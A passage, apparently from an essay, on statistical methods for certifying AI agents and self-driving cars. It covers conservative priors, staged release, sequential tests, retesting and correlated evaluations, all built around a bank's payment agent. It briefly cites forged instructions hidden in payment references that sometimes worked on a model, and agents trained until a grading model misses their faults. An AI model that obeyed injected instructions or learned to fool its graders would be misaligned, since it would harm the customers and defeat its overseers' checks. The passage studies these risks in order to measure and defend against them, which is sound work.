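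The least favourable prior for one claim may not be the least favourable for another. If the bank wants to predict a clean year, the worst fault is one just rare enough to go undetected in testing but still common enough to cause a failure within the year, and its rate may not be at the certificate's limit. Zhao and colleagues show that an assessor who reuses the worst prior from one question for another gets a result that is too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, have since solved the prediction problem in general form. An assessor can state confidence in any number of ranges for the failure rate, include past failures, and calculate the lowest probability of a clean future run consistent with both. They also warn that the method usually assumes independent trials, and that small departures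 from independence can change the result significantly.

Poor records can also undermine a cautious assessment. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines software that decides whether a self-driving car's safety monitor should intervene. The software can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a danger. If the log records that a failure occurred but not which kind, an assessor who tries to use it conservatively may still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. The bank would run the same risk if its log didn't distinguish wrongly blocked transfers from wrongly made ones.

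### What prior confidence is worth for self-driving cars

The RAND report on self-driving cars had estimated that they would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues applied the method to the same question. They imagined a company that aims to make its cars 100 times safer than human drivers. If the company is 90% confident before any road test that it has succeeded, it needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers. If it starts with 10% confidence, it needs 476 million.

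The conservative method saves miles here because the company is already 90% sure of a rate 100 times lower than the one it wants to demonstrate. For claims close to the company's engineering goal, the method requires more miles than the classical one, and no amount of clean driving can support a claim stricter than the goal.

Deaths change the picture sharply. Zhao and colleagues calculated the miles needed for 95% confidence in two cases, again starting from 90% confidence in the goal:

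| Claimed limit | Deaths observed | Miles with a uniform prior | Miles with the conservative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.12 deaths per billion miles | 1 | 1.15 billion | 3.88 billion |
| 8.72 deaths per billion miles | 43 | 6.40 billion | 78.9 billion |

The high figures come from a second assumption, that no car can do better than one death in 10¹⁵ miles, because tyres and engines sometimes fail. In both cases, the least favourable prior puts the company's 90% confidence at that floor. A car that safe would almost never kill anyone, so each death counts heavily against the belief that the company has met its goal. If the floor were one death in a trillion miles, the requirement after a single death would fall from 3.88 billion miles to about 2.2 billion. Once failures occur, the required mileage can depend as much on a guess about the best achievable car as on the driving record.

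### Releasing a system in stages

Even with 90% starting confidence, the bank needs 7.5 million clean sessions, which is nine months of the traffic that the certificate is supposed to authorise. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, describe the same circular problem for self-driving cars, where uncertainty about safety makes deployment hard to justify, but only deployment at scale can resolve that uncertainty.

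Koopman and Wagner would let a developer deploy with a reasonable expectation of safety, rather than high confidence in it, if the developer has tested as far as practicable, followed rigorous engineering practice, committed to learning from operation, and built a strong safety culture. The developer must respond to near misses as well as crashes, because near misses are usually more common and so reduce uncertainty sooner. It may not set low initial standards on the grounds that later updates will fix bugs.

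Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, give a formula for how far to deploy on how much evidence. It applies to what they call confidence bootstrapping, in which a developer releases a system on a small scale and uses each safe period to justify a larger release. The claim to be justified is that the system will get through a stated amount of further use without a mishap, which is more modest than a claim about its failure rate. If the system has already completed T sessions cleanly, the worst-case chance that it will complete another kT cleanly depends only on k and on the starting confidence that it is fault-free. To be 95% confident of another T clean sessions, the developer must start out 82% confident that the system is fault-free. The starting confidence must be 92% for another 5T sessions and about 95% for another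 100T, at which point the clean record adds almost nothing.

Suppose the bank starts from 92% and opens the agent to a few customers. If the first 3,000 real sessions are clean, the bank can be 95% confident that the next 15,000 will be too. If they are, the total of 18,000 supports another 90,000. If every batch stays clean, the next two can be 540,000 and 3.24 million sessions. The bank would then have nearly 3.9 million clean sessions, enough to support 19 million more, or almost two years of full traffic.

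How long a clean record supports further use also depends on how quickly use grows. If the bank adds customers at a steady rate, total use grows with the square of the time elapsed, so a clean year supports only √6 − 1, or about 1.45, further years, instead of the five it would support with a constant number of customers. A sudden jump in customers shortens the period further, so the bank may want to add them in phases.

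The stages raise the bank's confidence only modestly, because it was already 92% confident that the agent would never fail. They help mainly in the other 8% of cases, where a small release limits how many bad transfers the agent can make before anyone notices. A single unauthorised transfer would end the process, because it would prove that the agent is not fault-free and reduce the calculated confidence to zero. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, but call their method inadequate for a widely used system that will eventually have some mishaps even if it is acceptably safe.

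The arithmetic also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes between stages, whereas Koopman and Wagner rely on developers to keep improving the system. A developer who updates the system can keep counting earlier results only with good evidence that each update makes it no worse. The same problem arises when a certificate has to cover a new version. Changes in use are easier to handle. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven safely through the winter and now faces summer roads, which its assessor is 90% confident are no more dangerous. In the example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. The bank would have trouble reaching even that level of confidence about later stages, because it would probably pilot the agent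 with its easiest customers.

### The risk while the claim may still be wrong

A developer who releases a system on 90% confidence that it is safe also has to consider the 10% chance that it isn't. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, gives an example from aviation. If 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most a 1 in 10 million chance of an accident per flight, but the other 10% have a 1 in 100 chance, then a passenger on a new model faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000. Nearly all of that risk comes from the chance that the certificate is wrong, so certifying to a lower accident rate would hardly reduce it.

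Suppose there is a 90% chance that the bank's agent meets its limit and a 10% chance that it fails once in 1,000 sessions. The chance of a bad transfer in the next session is then about 1 in 10,000, a thousand times the certified limit. Sessions without failures would soon make such a high rate implausible, but a rarer fault would take longer to rule out. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) calculate in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* that an assessor who is 80% confident in a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 needs 1,000 clean uses before the worst-case risk of failure on the next use falls to 1 in 10,000.

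Strigini recommends "backup claims" for this early period. The bank might argue that even if its main claim is wrong, the payment system's own fraud checks keep bad transfers below 1 in 100,000 sessions. If the bank were certain of this backup claim, the risk in the next session would fall from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in a million. Regulators already like to see such supporting material, which would be unnecessary if the main claim were certain.

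### Where 90% confidence could come from

None of these calculations justifies 90% confidence that an agent built on a large neural network will never make an unauthorised transfer.

For conventional software, the confidence can come from the development process. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, treat each finished program as a random draw from all the programs the process could have produced. An assessor can then use earlier products to estimate the probability that a new one has no faults. By the track-record formula in the previous section, eight fault-free products out of eight would justify a probability of 90%. But nobody can know that an earlier product was fault-free, only that it ran for a long time without showing a fault. A bank deploying its first agent also has no earlier products to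 use as evidence.

Verification can also justify confidence, if engineers know that their checks catch nearly every fault. They can sometimes prove a simple program correct, but they have no comparable method for a large neural network. In their bootstrapping paper, Bishop and colleagues accept that a zero failure rate is plausible for very simple systems. They generally reject it for the control functions of self-driving cars, because these are complex and depend heavily on machine learning. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) cites the known fatal failures of such cars as a reason to assume a failure rate above zero and to aim for "safe enough" instead of perfection. The record of AI agents supports the same assumption. Hidden instructions sometimes worked on Anthropic's Fable 5.1 when its safeguards were off, so no one could defend the belief that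 the model alone is fault-free.

One reply is that the bootstrapping arithmetic still holds approximately if the failure rate is not zero but is low enough to make no practical difference over the period in question. An agent that fails on average once in 10 million sessions has only a 1% chance of failing in its first 100,000, so a belief in that rate could support a pilot of that size, but not a full year of 10 million sessions, when the chance of at least one failure would be 63%. Further clean sessions would not help, since the worst-case prediction can never improve on the rate that the assessor assumed. The assessor also still needs a basis for the belief, and Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, called the question of how to support strong enough prior beliefs "an unsolved problem".

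Assessors could instead build up the belief from things they can measure. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, estimate how often hazards arise on the road and how often a car's perception or planning fails to deal with them, then combine the two into an accident rate. The bank could similarly combine the frequency of forged instructions with the rate at which its agent obeys them, though the result would cover only the dangers the bank had thought to include. Assessors could also start from a base rate if companies and regulators found out how often past safety claims proved wrong, and how badly, as Bishop and colleagues propose in their paper on inevitable doubt.

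The most promising reply for the bank is to place the belief in something simpler than the network. It could add a short conventional program that releases money only after the account holder confirms the payee and the amount on their own phone. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues describe a result by Littlewood and Rushby for such a pair, a complex system that certainly has faults and a simple one that may have none:

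probability that both fail ≤ failure rate of the complex system × probability that the simple one is not fault-free

The bound assumes that a faulty checker fails whenever the agent does, so the bank does not need to show that their errors are unrelated. If the agent attempts an unauthorised transfer in 1 in 1,000 sessions, a checker with a 90% chance of being fault-free brings the risk per session down to 1 in 10,000. To reach 1 in 10 million, the bank would need 99.99% confidence that the checker is fault-free. If the bank has 5% doubt about each of the two figures, it has up to 10% doubt about their product.

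Car makers use safety monitors in a similar way, but Bishop and colleagues do not think they solve the problem for ordinary traffic. Dangerous situations there can be hard to detect, and a monitor's effectiveness depends on the vehicle it is installed in. The bank's checker has an easier task because it only compares a payment with a recorded approval. It would still let through a transfer that the agent had misled a customer into confirming, so the bank would have to decide whether such a transfer counts as authorised before calling the checker fault-free.

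## How much evidence is enough, and when testing may stop

Clean sessions, a staged release and a simple payment checker can each lower the odds that the bank's agent is unsafe. The bank still has to decide how low those odds must be before it releases the agent. With a threshold rule, the bank decides in advance what evidence will be enough.

### The two numbers in a threshold rule

A threshold rule needs an accepted failure rate, which is how often the agent may fail, and an accepted error level, which is the chance the bank will take of certifying an agent that fails more often than that. *PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) specifies these separately in a method for certifying machine-learning models against deliberately altered inputs. In that method, α is the accepted failure rate under attack and ζ is the accepted error level. The probability of declaring a model safe when its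 true failure rate under attack is above α is less than ζ.

The bank's certificate gives a failure rate of 1 in 10 million sessions but no error level. The rule of three uses 5%, and other levels need different numbers of clean sessions:

| Accepted failure rate | 10% error | 5% error | 1% error | 0.1% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| 1 in 10 million | 23 million | 30 million | 46 million | 69 million |

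Cutting the error level from 1% to 0.1% takes 50% more testing, while cutting the failure rate tenfold takes ten times as much. A developer can therefore reach an impressive confidence level with relatively little testing by choosing a lenient failure rate, and a reader needs both numbers to notice this.

A strict rule also rejects good systems. If the bank demands 30 million sessions without a failure, it has a 78% chance of rejecting an agent that fails half as often as the limit allows. To have a 95% chance of passing, an agent would have to fail no more than about once in 580 million sessions.

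The bank must also state the rate for the right unit. A fraudster who fails once can try again, so the bank might want at most a 1% chance that a campaign of 1,000 attempts succeeds. Single attempts would then have to succeed less than about once in 100,000, and showing this at a 5% error level takes about 300,000 test attempts with no successes. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study attacks with several stages, where the evidence needed depends on how much progress a failed attempt erases. Suppose a fraud takes two steps, each of which works once in 1,000 tries. If every failure sends the fraudster back to the start, 2,000 attempts have about a 0.2% chance of success. If the fraudster keeps the first step once it has worked, the chance is about 59%.

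### Setting the threshold from the costs of a mistake

The bank could choose its error level by convention, but Kaur derives the required strength of evidence from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe system divided by the cost of delaying a safe one. Releasing is the better choice if its expected cost is no higher than that of waiting:

probability unsafe × cost of unsafe release ≤ probability safe × cost of delay

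Dividing both sides by the probability that the system is safe and by the cost of an unsafe release leaves the posterior odds on the left and 1/L on the right. Since the posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, the evidence is enough when

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds)

Kaur's example is a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay and starts from even odds. The regulator therefore needs a likelihood ratio of 1/100. If the acceptable failure rate is half the unsafe one, reaching that ratio takes 915 clean trials for an unsafe rate of 1 in 100, 9,204 for 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 for 1 in 10,000. Raising the factor of 100 to a million only triples these numbers, so the number of trials depends far more on how rare the failure is than on exactly how much worse an unsafe release is than a delay.

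Suppose that releasing a faulty agent would cost the bank $10 million and an unnecessary delay would cost $100,000, so L is again 100 and the rule requires the odds of a fault to be no higher than 1 to 100. The bank's engineers began with odds of 1 to 4 that the agent had a fault causing one bad transfer in 1,000 sessions, so they need a likelihood ratio of 1/25. The 3,000 clean sessions gave about 1/20, which leaves the odds at 1 to 80. Releasing the agent now has an expected cost of about $123,000, and holding it back about $99,000. Another 218 clean sessions, at 10 cents each, would lower the odds enough to release it.

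The prior odds are easier to abuse than the costs. Engineers who put the odds of a fault at 1 to 200 would already be below the 1 to 100 required for release, and could release the agent without testing it. A developer who chooses the prior largely decides how much testing is needed, which is a good reason to have someone else choose it or to use the conservative methods of the previous section.

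The formula also assigns the same cost to every unsafe agent, although an agent that fails once in 1,000 sessions would make a thousand times as many bad transfers as one that fails once in a million. And it does not specify whose costs to include. The bank pays for a delay, while its customers bear part of the cost of a bad transfer.

### Who should decide that the evidence is enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that statistical expertise cannot remove this element of choice. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so scientists who accept or reject one must judge whether the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should demand more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner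 wondered what probability of avoiding an uncontrollable chain reaction the Manhattan Project's scientists had required before detonating the first atomic bomb, and whether they had ever framed the question that way.

Rudner argued that scientists must judge how much evidence is enough even if they only report how strong the evidence is and leave the decision to others. In his view, a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this is the right probability, and accepting that hypothesis requires the same judgement.

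Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, defended the objection with the example of a batch of polio vaccine. The evidence that the batch contains no live virus might be good enough for a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys, but not for a doctor who wants to inoculate children. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all will give one of them the wrong answer. Using the strictest standard for everyone doesn't help, because it would reject a batch that is good enough for the monkeys. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should supply a probability and let the vet and the doctor each decide.

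Jeffrey admitted that this view has serious difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence supports hypotheses, and it doesn't resemble ordinary science, in which textbooks state Maxwell's equations without attaching a probability. He answered Rudner's reply by saying that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any others, but he still counted the reply among the most serious difficulties.

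A certificate is a decision about a named use, so Rudner's argument applies to it. Jeffrey's advice better suits the evaluators who supply the evidence. If a testing firm reports failures, trials and catch rates rather than just a pass, a bank whose agent moves money and a shop whose agent tracks parcels can each apply its own threshold. The evaluators will still make some value judgements, for example when they decide whether an agent that prepares an unauthorised transfer and then cancels it has failed.

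Jeffrey also discussed how cautious a decision-maker should be. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the option whose greatest risk is smallest, and showed that this usually amounts to assuming the least favourable prior. Conservative Bayesian inference also assumes the least favourable prior. Jeffrey thought Wald's rule too pessimistic as a general policy but sensible in some situations, and regretted that nobody had explained which ones.

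### An authority sets the rate and a tool bounds it

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that a public authority, rather than the developer, choose the accepted failure rate. They point out that the EU's AI Act and similar frameworks expect developers to control risk but don't quantify how much risk is acceptable. In the first stage of their proposal, the authority sets the rate and the range of inputs it applies to. They compare this to setting a speed limit, which means implicitly accepting the accidents that still happen below it. In the second stage, a statistical tool calculates an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system passes only if the bound is no higher than the accepted rate. Anyone with access to the system can later repeat the test using the same accepted rate and input range, and a bad result invalidates the certificate.

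The tool for a single input is called RoMA. For a photo of a pedestrian that a car's vision network classifies correctly, testers would:

1. make many slightly altered copies of the photo, for instance with added glare or noise;
2. record the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each copy;
3. check whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), transforming them mathematically if they do not;
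4. use the fitted curve to calculate how often a score would cross the line that counts as a failure.

An extension, gRoMA, averages the results over many photos. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, to account for sampling only some of the possible photos.

Fitting a curve lets testers estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in their sample, but the estimate depends on a part of the curve they can't check. On a normal distribution, a one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the mean, and a sample of 10,000 scores would almost never include one beyond five. Suppose that 1 altered photo in 100,000 triggers a flaw that makes the network miss the pedestrian. A sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of including no such photo. Its scores might then fit the curve perfectly and give an estimated failure rate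 of one in a billion, when the true rate is 10,000 times higher. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, and that testers can therefore certify an unsafe system.

The cited comparisons of RoMA with exact calculations are encouraging, but they concern common failures. On small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, RoMA came within 1% of the true probabilities. In a test with random typing errors, its robustness estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of the true values, even though such data often fail the check for normality. An error of 0.17 points is small for a failure rate of about 6%, but it is 1.7 million times as large as a limit of one in a billion.

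To bound the failure rate at one in a billion with 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples even if none fails, whereas the exact calculation for a record with no failures requires 4.6 billion. In gRoMA, the inequality also accounts only for error from the choice of photos, so any error in fitting the curves carries over into the final bound. And because testers start from photos that the network classifies correctly, the score leaves out any pedestrian the network misses in the original photo.

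If the scores don't fit a normal distribution, Levy and Perl suggest counting failures exhaustively, which is practical only for small networks, or narrowing the range of inputs until the scores fit. Narrowing the range after seeing the results would undo much of the benefit of fixing it in advance. The bank's agent also reads text, for which the normality assumption is least reliable, and must withstand deliberate fraud, which RoMA isn't designed to measure. The bank could still adopt the first stage, with its regulator setting the rate, and count clean sessions for the second.

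### Stopping early

A fixed test requires the bank to decide before it starts how many sessions to run. The sequential probability ratio test, which Wald published in 1945, instead updates the likelihood ratio after every session and stops when the evidence is strong enough to decide either way.

Suppose the bank wants to distinguish an agent that fails once in 1,000 sessions from one that fails once in 10,000, with at most about a 5% chance of error in each direction. It tracks the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results at the higher failure rate divided by their probability at the lower rate. It certifies the agent if the ratio falls to 1/19 and rejects it if the ratio reaches 19 (0.95 divided by 0.05). Each clean session multiplies the ratio by about 0.9991, and each failure multiplies it by 10. An agent with no failures passes after 3,270 sessions. One failure adds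 about 2,560 sessions to the requirement, and two failures within about the first 1,800 sessions lead to rejection.

A fixed test with the same error levels would need about 6,300 sessions and allow two failures. The sequential test needs about 4,200 on average when the agent is the better of the two. Similarly, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that sequential testing can save up to 40% of trials on average when a dangerous capability is absent. According to *agent-risk* (2026), a paper on assessing changes to AI agents, such tests approach the theoretical minimum amount of testing as the accepted error levels fall.

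The savings come mostly from rejecting bad agents early and from not having to plan for the occasional failure of a good one. A clean record is no more informative, so the bank would still need about 33 million clean sessions to distinguish an agent that fails once in 10 million sessions from one that fails once in 100 million.

The bank may prefer to check its results every morning and stop whenever it likes. An ordinary confidence bound has a 5% chance of being too low at one sample size chosen in advance. If the bank recalculates the bound daily and stops on the day it is lowest, the chance of error is higher. A confidence sequence is a series of bounds, one after each session, with a 95% probability that all of them are correct, so the bank can stop at any time, for any reason, without raising the chance of error above 5%.

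One way to construct such bounds is to imagine a gambler who bets against a particular failure rate, at odds that would be fair if that rate were true. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who makes only fair bets and never borrows has at most a 1 in 20 chance of multiplying the original stake by 20, however long the game lasts. If the gambler reaches 20 times the stake, the tester can rule out that failure rate at the 5% level.

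A gambler who bets everything on each session being clean reproduces the rule of three, with a bound of 0.1% on the failure rate after 3,000 clean sessions, but one failure leaves nothing to bet with. Spreading the stake evenly over all possible failure rates lets the gambler keep betting after a failure, but raises the bound for the same clean record to 0.37%. If the gambler puts half the stake on an unbroken clean run and spreads the other half, the bound is 0.12%. A tester who expects a clean record can therefore keep the freedom to stop at any time with only a slightly higher bound, provided they fix the betting plan before the first session.

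### Retesting until the system passes

These methods work only if the tester counts every trial. A system that fails in 1% of trials has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of passing a test that requires 100 trials without a failure. If the developer may run the test up to five times and report only the first pass, that chance rises to about 90%.

The 100 clean trials in the final report are genuine, but they are much weaker evidence than they appear. Passing a single planned test gives a likelihood ratio of 0.37 for a system that fails 1% of the time against one that practically never fails. Passing at least once in five attempts gives 0.90, which is hardly evidence at all. A stricter test only delays a misleading pass. With 299 trials per attempt, the system that fails 1% of the time has just a 5% chance of passing each attempt, but after 14 attempts it is more likely than not to have passed at least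 once.

Retesting can be less obvious, as when a tester changes the random seed, rewords the prompts, switches to a more lenient grader, or discards a failed session because of a supposed fault in the simulator. Each could have a legitimate reason, so the bank should decide beforehand what makes a session invalid and apply the same criteria to clean sessions. Kaur wants developers to register their target rates, sampling methods and decision criteria before deciding whether to release, partly so that they can't reinterpret the results afterwards.

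A certifier can also allow retests but make each one harder. If the first attempt uses an error level of 2.5% and each retest halves it, the total stays below 5% however many attempts the developer makes. For an accepted failure rate of 1%, the developer needs 368 clean trials on the first attempt, 437 on the second and 505 on the third. Honest developers lose little, because each retest requires only about 69 more clean trials than the attempt before.

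### Testing a repaired system

A developer whose system fails will normally repair it and test again, and this should be allowed. It becomes a problem if the repair and the new test are both based on the same failures.

Suppose the bank's agent obeyed a forged instruction in 3 of 3,000 sessions, and its engineers added a filter. The filter may recognise forged instructions in general, or it may block only those three messages and close copies of them. The agent will pass a rerun of the same 3,000 sessions in either case, so that clean result has a likelihood ratio of 1. A clean result on 3,000 new sessions from the same source would again have a likelihood ratio of about 1/20, because an agent with the narrow filter would still fail in about 1 in 1,000 sessions. Rerunning the old sessions still helps confirm that the filter handles the known attacks and has not broken anything else.

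The new sessions must be unfamiliar to the people who made the repair. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep test sets under controlled access. Even such a set becomes less useful over time, because every failure a developer is allowed to inspect informs the next repair.

An automated grader can cause the same problem. *Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI* shows that relying on learned evaluators or inferred feedback can introduce dependencies that invalidate a statistical certificate, so that a system appears certified while violating its safety constraints. If the bank trains its agent until a grading model approves every session, the agent may have learned behaviors whose faults the model doesn't detect. The model's approval would then be poor evidence, even on new sessions.

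Levy and Perl see quick repairs as an advantage of their scheme. A developer whose braking system fails at certain angles of glare can retrain it on those angles and apply again as part of its normal software updates. But if each test has a 1% chance of passing an unsafe version, a developer who submits 69 unsafe versions has an even chance of getting at least one certified. The shrinking error levels used for retests would also control this risk if the certifier counted every version as another attempt.

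The engineers should also reconsider their prior. The repaired agent has one fewer fault, but its builders have learned that their process can miss this kind of fault. If instructions hidden in payment references worked, instructions hidden in attachments may work too, so the bank has reason to test those more heavily than before.

### How AI companies set release thresholds

The thresholds in leading AI companies' safety frameworks mostly concern what a model can do. When a model crosses one, the company has to strengthen its safeguards or make a better argument for safety. In May, OpenAI (2026) described its *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Under this framework, the company does not deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, the company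 must also minimize these risks sufficiently during development, whether or not it plans a release.

OpenAI first applied the higher threshold in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Although the evaluations were preliminary, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

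Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a wider slowdown, prompted by the Astra results and a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was also holding back its largest planned training run until it had more evidence of alignment. Under a rule it had adopted for serious monitoring alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

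On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that, after more tests, the company believed the model did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI released the model two days later with stronger protections, and had planned to offer its most advanced cybersecurity capabilities only to a group of testers at first. Crossing the threshold therefore changed the safeguards and the terms of access but did not prevent the release. The release depended on whether the safeguards had reduced the risk "sufficiently", which left the company to judge how much risk to accept.

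Anthropic has moved away from fixed rules. The original version of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The May 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* still allowed deployment only if a model was sufficiently far below the relevant thresholds or the required safeguards were ready. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

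Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps capability thresholds but asks for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained. The standard is a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow it unilaterally, because it believes that pausing while less careful competitors continue could make the world less safe. But it does promise to meet the standard, and to delay if necessary, when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon.

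The company must also explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. This resembles the cost-based rule, though the policy sets neither a cost ratio nor an error level. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks, the board and an oversight trust must approve it too. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and that developers may disagree about what counts as a good risk assessment.

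Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a sabotage risk report for the model, although its policy then required one only for models above the threshold.

In its later system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of the threshold for replacing rare experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons. It released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. OpenAI, by contrast, had treated its doubt about Astra as a reason to act as if that model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic may have had stronger evidence, but outsiders can't tell whether that explains the difference without knowing how much uncertainty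 each company was prepared to accept.

No finite number of trials can completely rule out a danger, so "we cannot rule it out" is a usable threshold only if it specifies a failure rate and an error level. For example, the bank could assume that its agent's failure rate may exceed the certified limit until the agent has completed 30 million independent, representative sessions without an unauthorised transfer. Until then, the bank would require customers to confirm every payment on their own phones.

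## Combining the results of many evaluations

Besides its clean sessions, the bank has results from red-team campaigns and from tests for leaked account details, as well as evidence about its payment checker. The obvious way to combine these is to multiply their effects on the odds of a fault. If two clean results each cut the odds by a factor of 10, together they would cut them by a factor of 100.

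Multiplying is correct if the tests are conditionally independent. This means that among unsafe agents, those that pass one test are no more likely than the others to pass the next, and the same holds among safe agents. Tests that share scripts, graders or assumptions usually fail this condition.

### Many sessions from a few scripts

Sessions within a single test can fail the same condition. If the bank's testers made their 3,000 sessions by rewording 50 scripts, with 60 sessions to a script, the record carries less information than 3,000 independent sessions would. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, which Kaur applies to safety tests:

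design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of sessions per script, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two sessions from the same script. Dividing the number of sessions by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent sessions that would carry the same information. If ρ is 0.1, the bank's design effect is 6.9 and its 3,000 sessions have an effective sample size of about 435. By the rule of three, the bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.7%.

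Kaur treats this substitution as a rough guide and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets each script have its own failure rate. With the same ρ, that model gives the bank a bound of about 0.3%, as if it had run 940 independent sessions. The answers differ because, as *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) explains, a dataset has no single effective sample size. In one of the paper's experiments, 1,000 rows of data were equivalent to about 217 independent observations at the median and about 621 at the 95th percentile.

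Correlation between results can greatly reduce the number of independent results they are equivalent to. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, collected 2,400 answers to 120 prompts and found that they were equivalent to about 407 independent answers. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance with about 45 questions for each underlying rule, ρ was about 0.9. The set was equivalent to about 130 independent questions, which widened the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. The clustered attacks in Anthropic's browsing test fit a beta-binomial model with a ρ of about 0.4, so its 1,100 attempts were equivalent to roughly 240 independent ones.

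Rewording can also add only a limited amount of evidence. However many versions the testers write, 50 scripts with a ρ of 0.1 can never provide more evidence than 500 independent sessions (50 divided by 0.1). *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the same limit for a single group of correlated judgments. Adding another 50 scripts would double the bank's effective sample size.

The bank cannot estimate ρ from a record with no failures, because the outcomes do not vary. It would have to use results from an earlier version of the agent that sometimes failed, or assume a high value to be cautious.

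### Repeating the same prompt

Models often respond differently to the same prompt, so testers may run each prompt several times. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how consistent models are across repeats. They gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into families of four similar questions, and asked each question six times.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered correctly on 95.6% of single tries. If all tries were independent, it would have had about a 49% chance (0.956¹⁶) of getting all four questions in a family right on four tries each. The actual figure was 80.5%, mostly because repeated tries at the same question tended to give the same result. The model had a 93.8% chance of getting a question right on all four tries, compared with 84% if the tries were independent. Its results on different questions in a family were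 close to independent, since full independence between questions would have given 77.4% (0.938⁴), not far below 80.5%. Among the top 12 models, the correlation within a family was only 0.09 to 0.20.

A new variant was therefore more informative than another try at the old one, but repeats were still useful. Of the questions a model failed at least once, it failed about half on all six tries, on average, and the rest only sometimes. The bank's agent could have either kind of fault. If it always obeys a certain forged instruction, one session exposes the fault and repeats add nothing. If it obeys the instruction one time in 20, a single session will probably miss the fault. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, and they tested accuracy rather than safety, so the bank shouldn't assume that its own correlations would be as low.

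### Tests that share a blind spot

Suppose the bank has two evaluations for unauthorised transfers. A safe agent always passes both, and each evaluation misses an unsafe agent 10% of the time for reasons of its own. If nothing connects the misses, both evaluations miss an unsafe agent 1% of the time. But suppose there is also a 5% chance that they share a blind spot, such as a grading model that mistakes disguised transfers for refunds, and that an unsafe agent would then pass both. The joint miss rate is

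0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.10 ≈ 0.06

Two clean results therefore cut the odds of a fault by a factor of about 17, not 100. A third evaluation with the same blind spot would lower the joint miss rate only to 5.1%, and adding more like it could not bring the rate below 5%.

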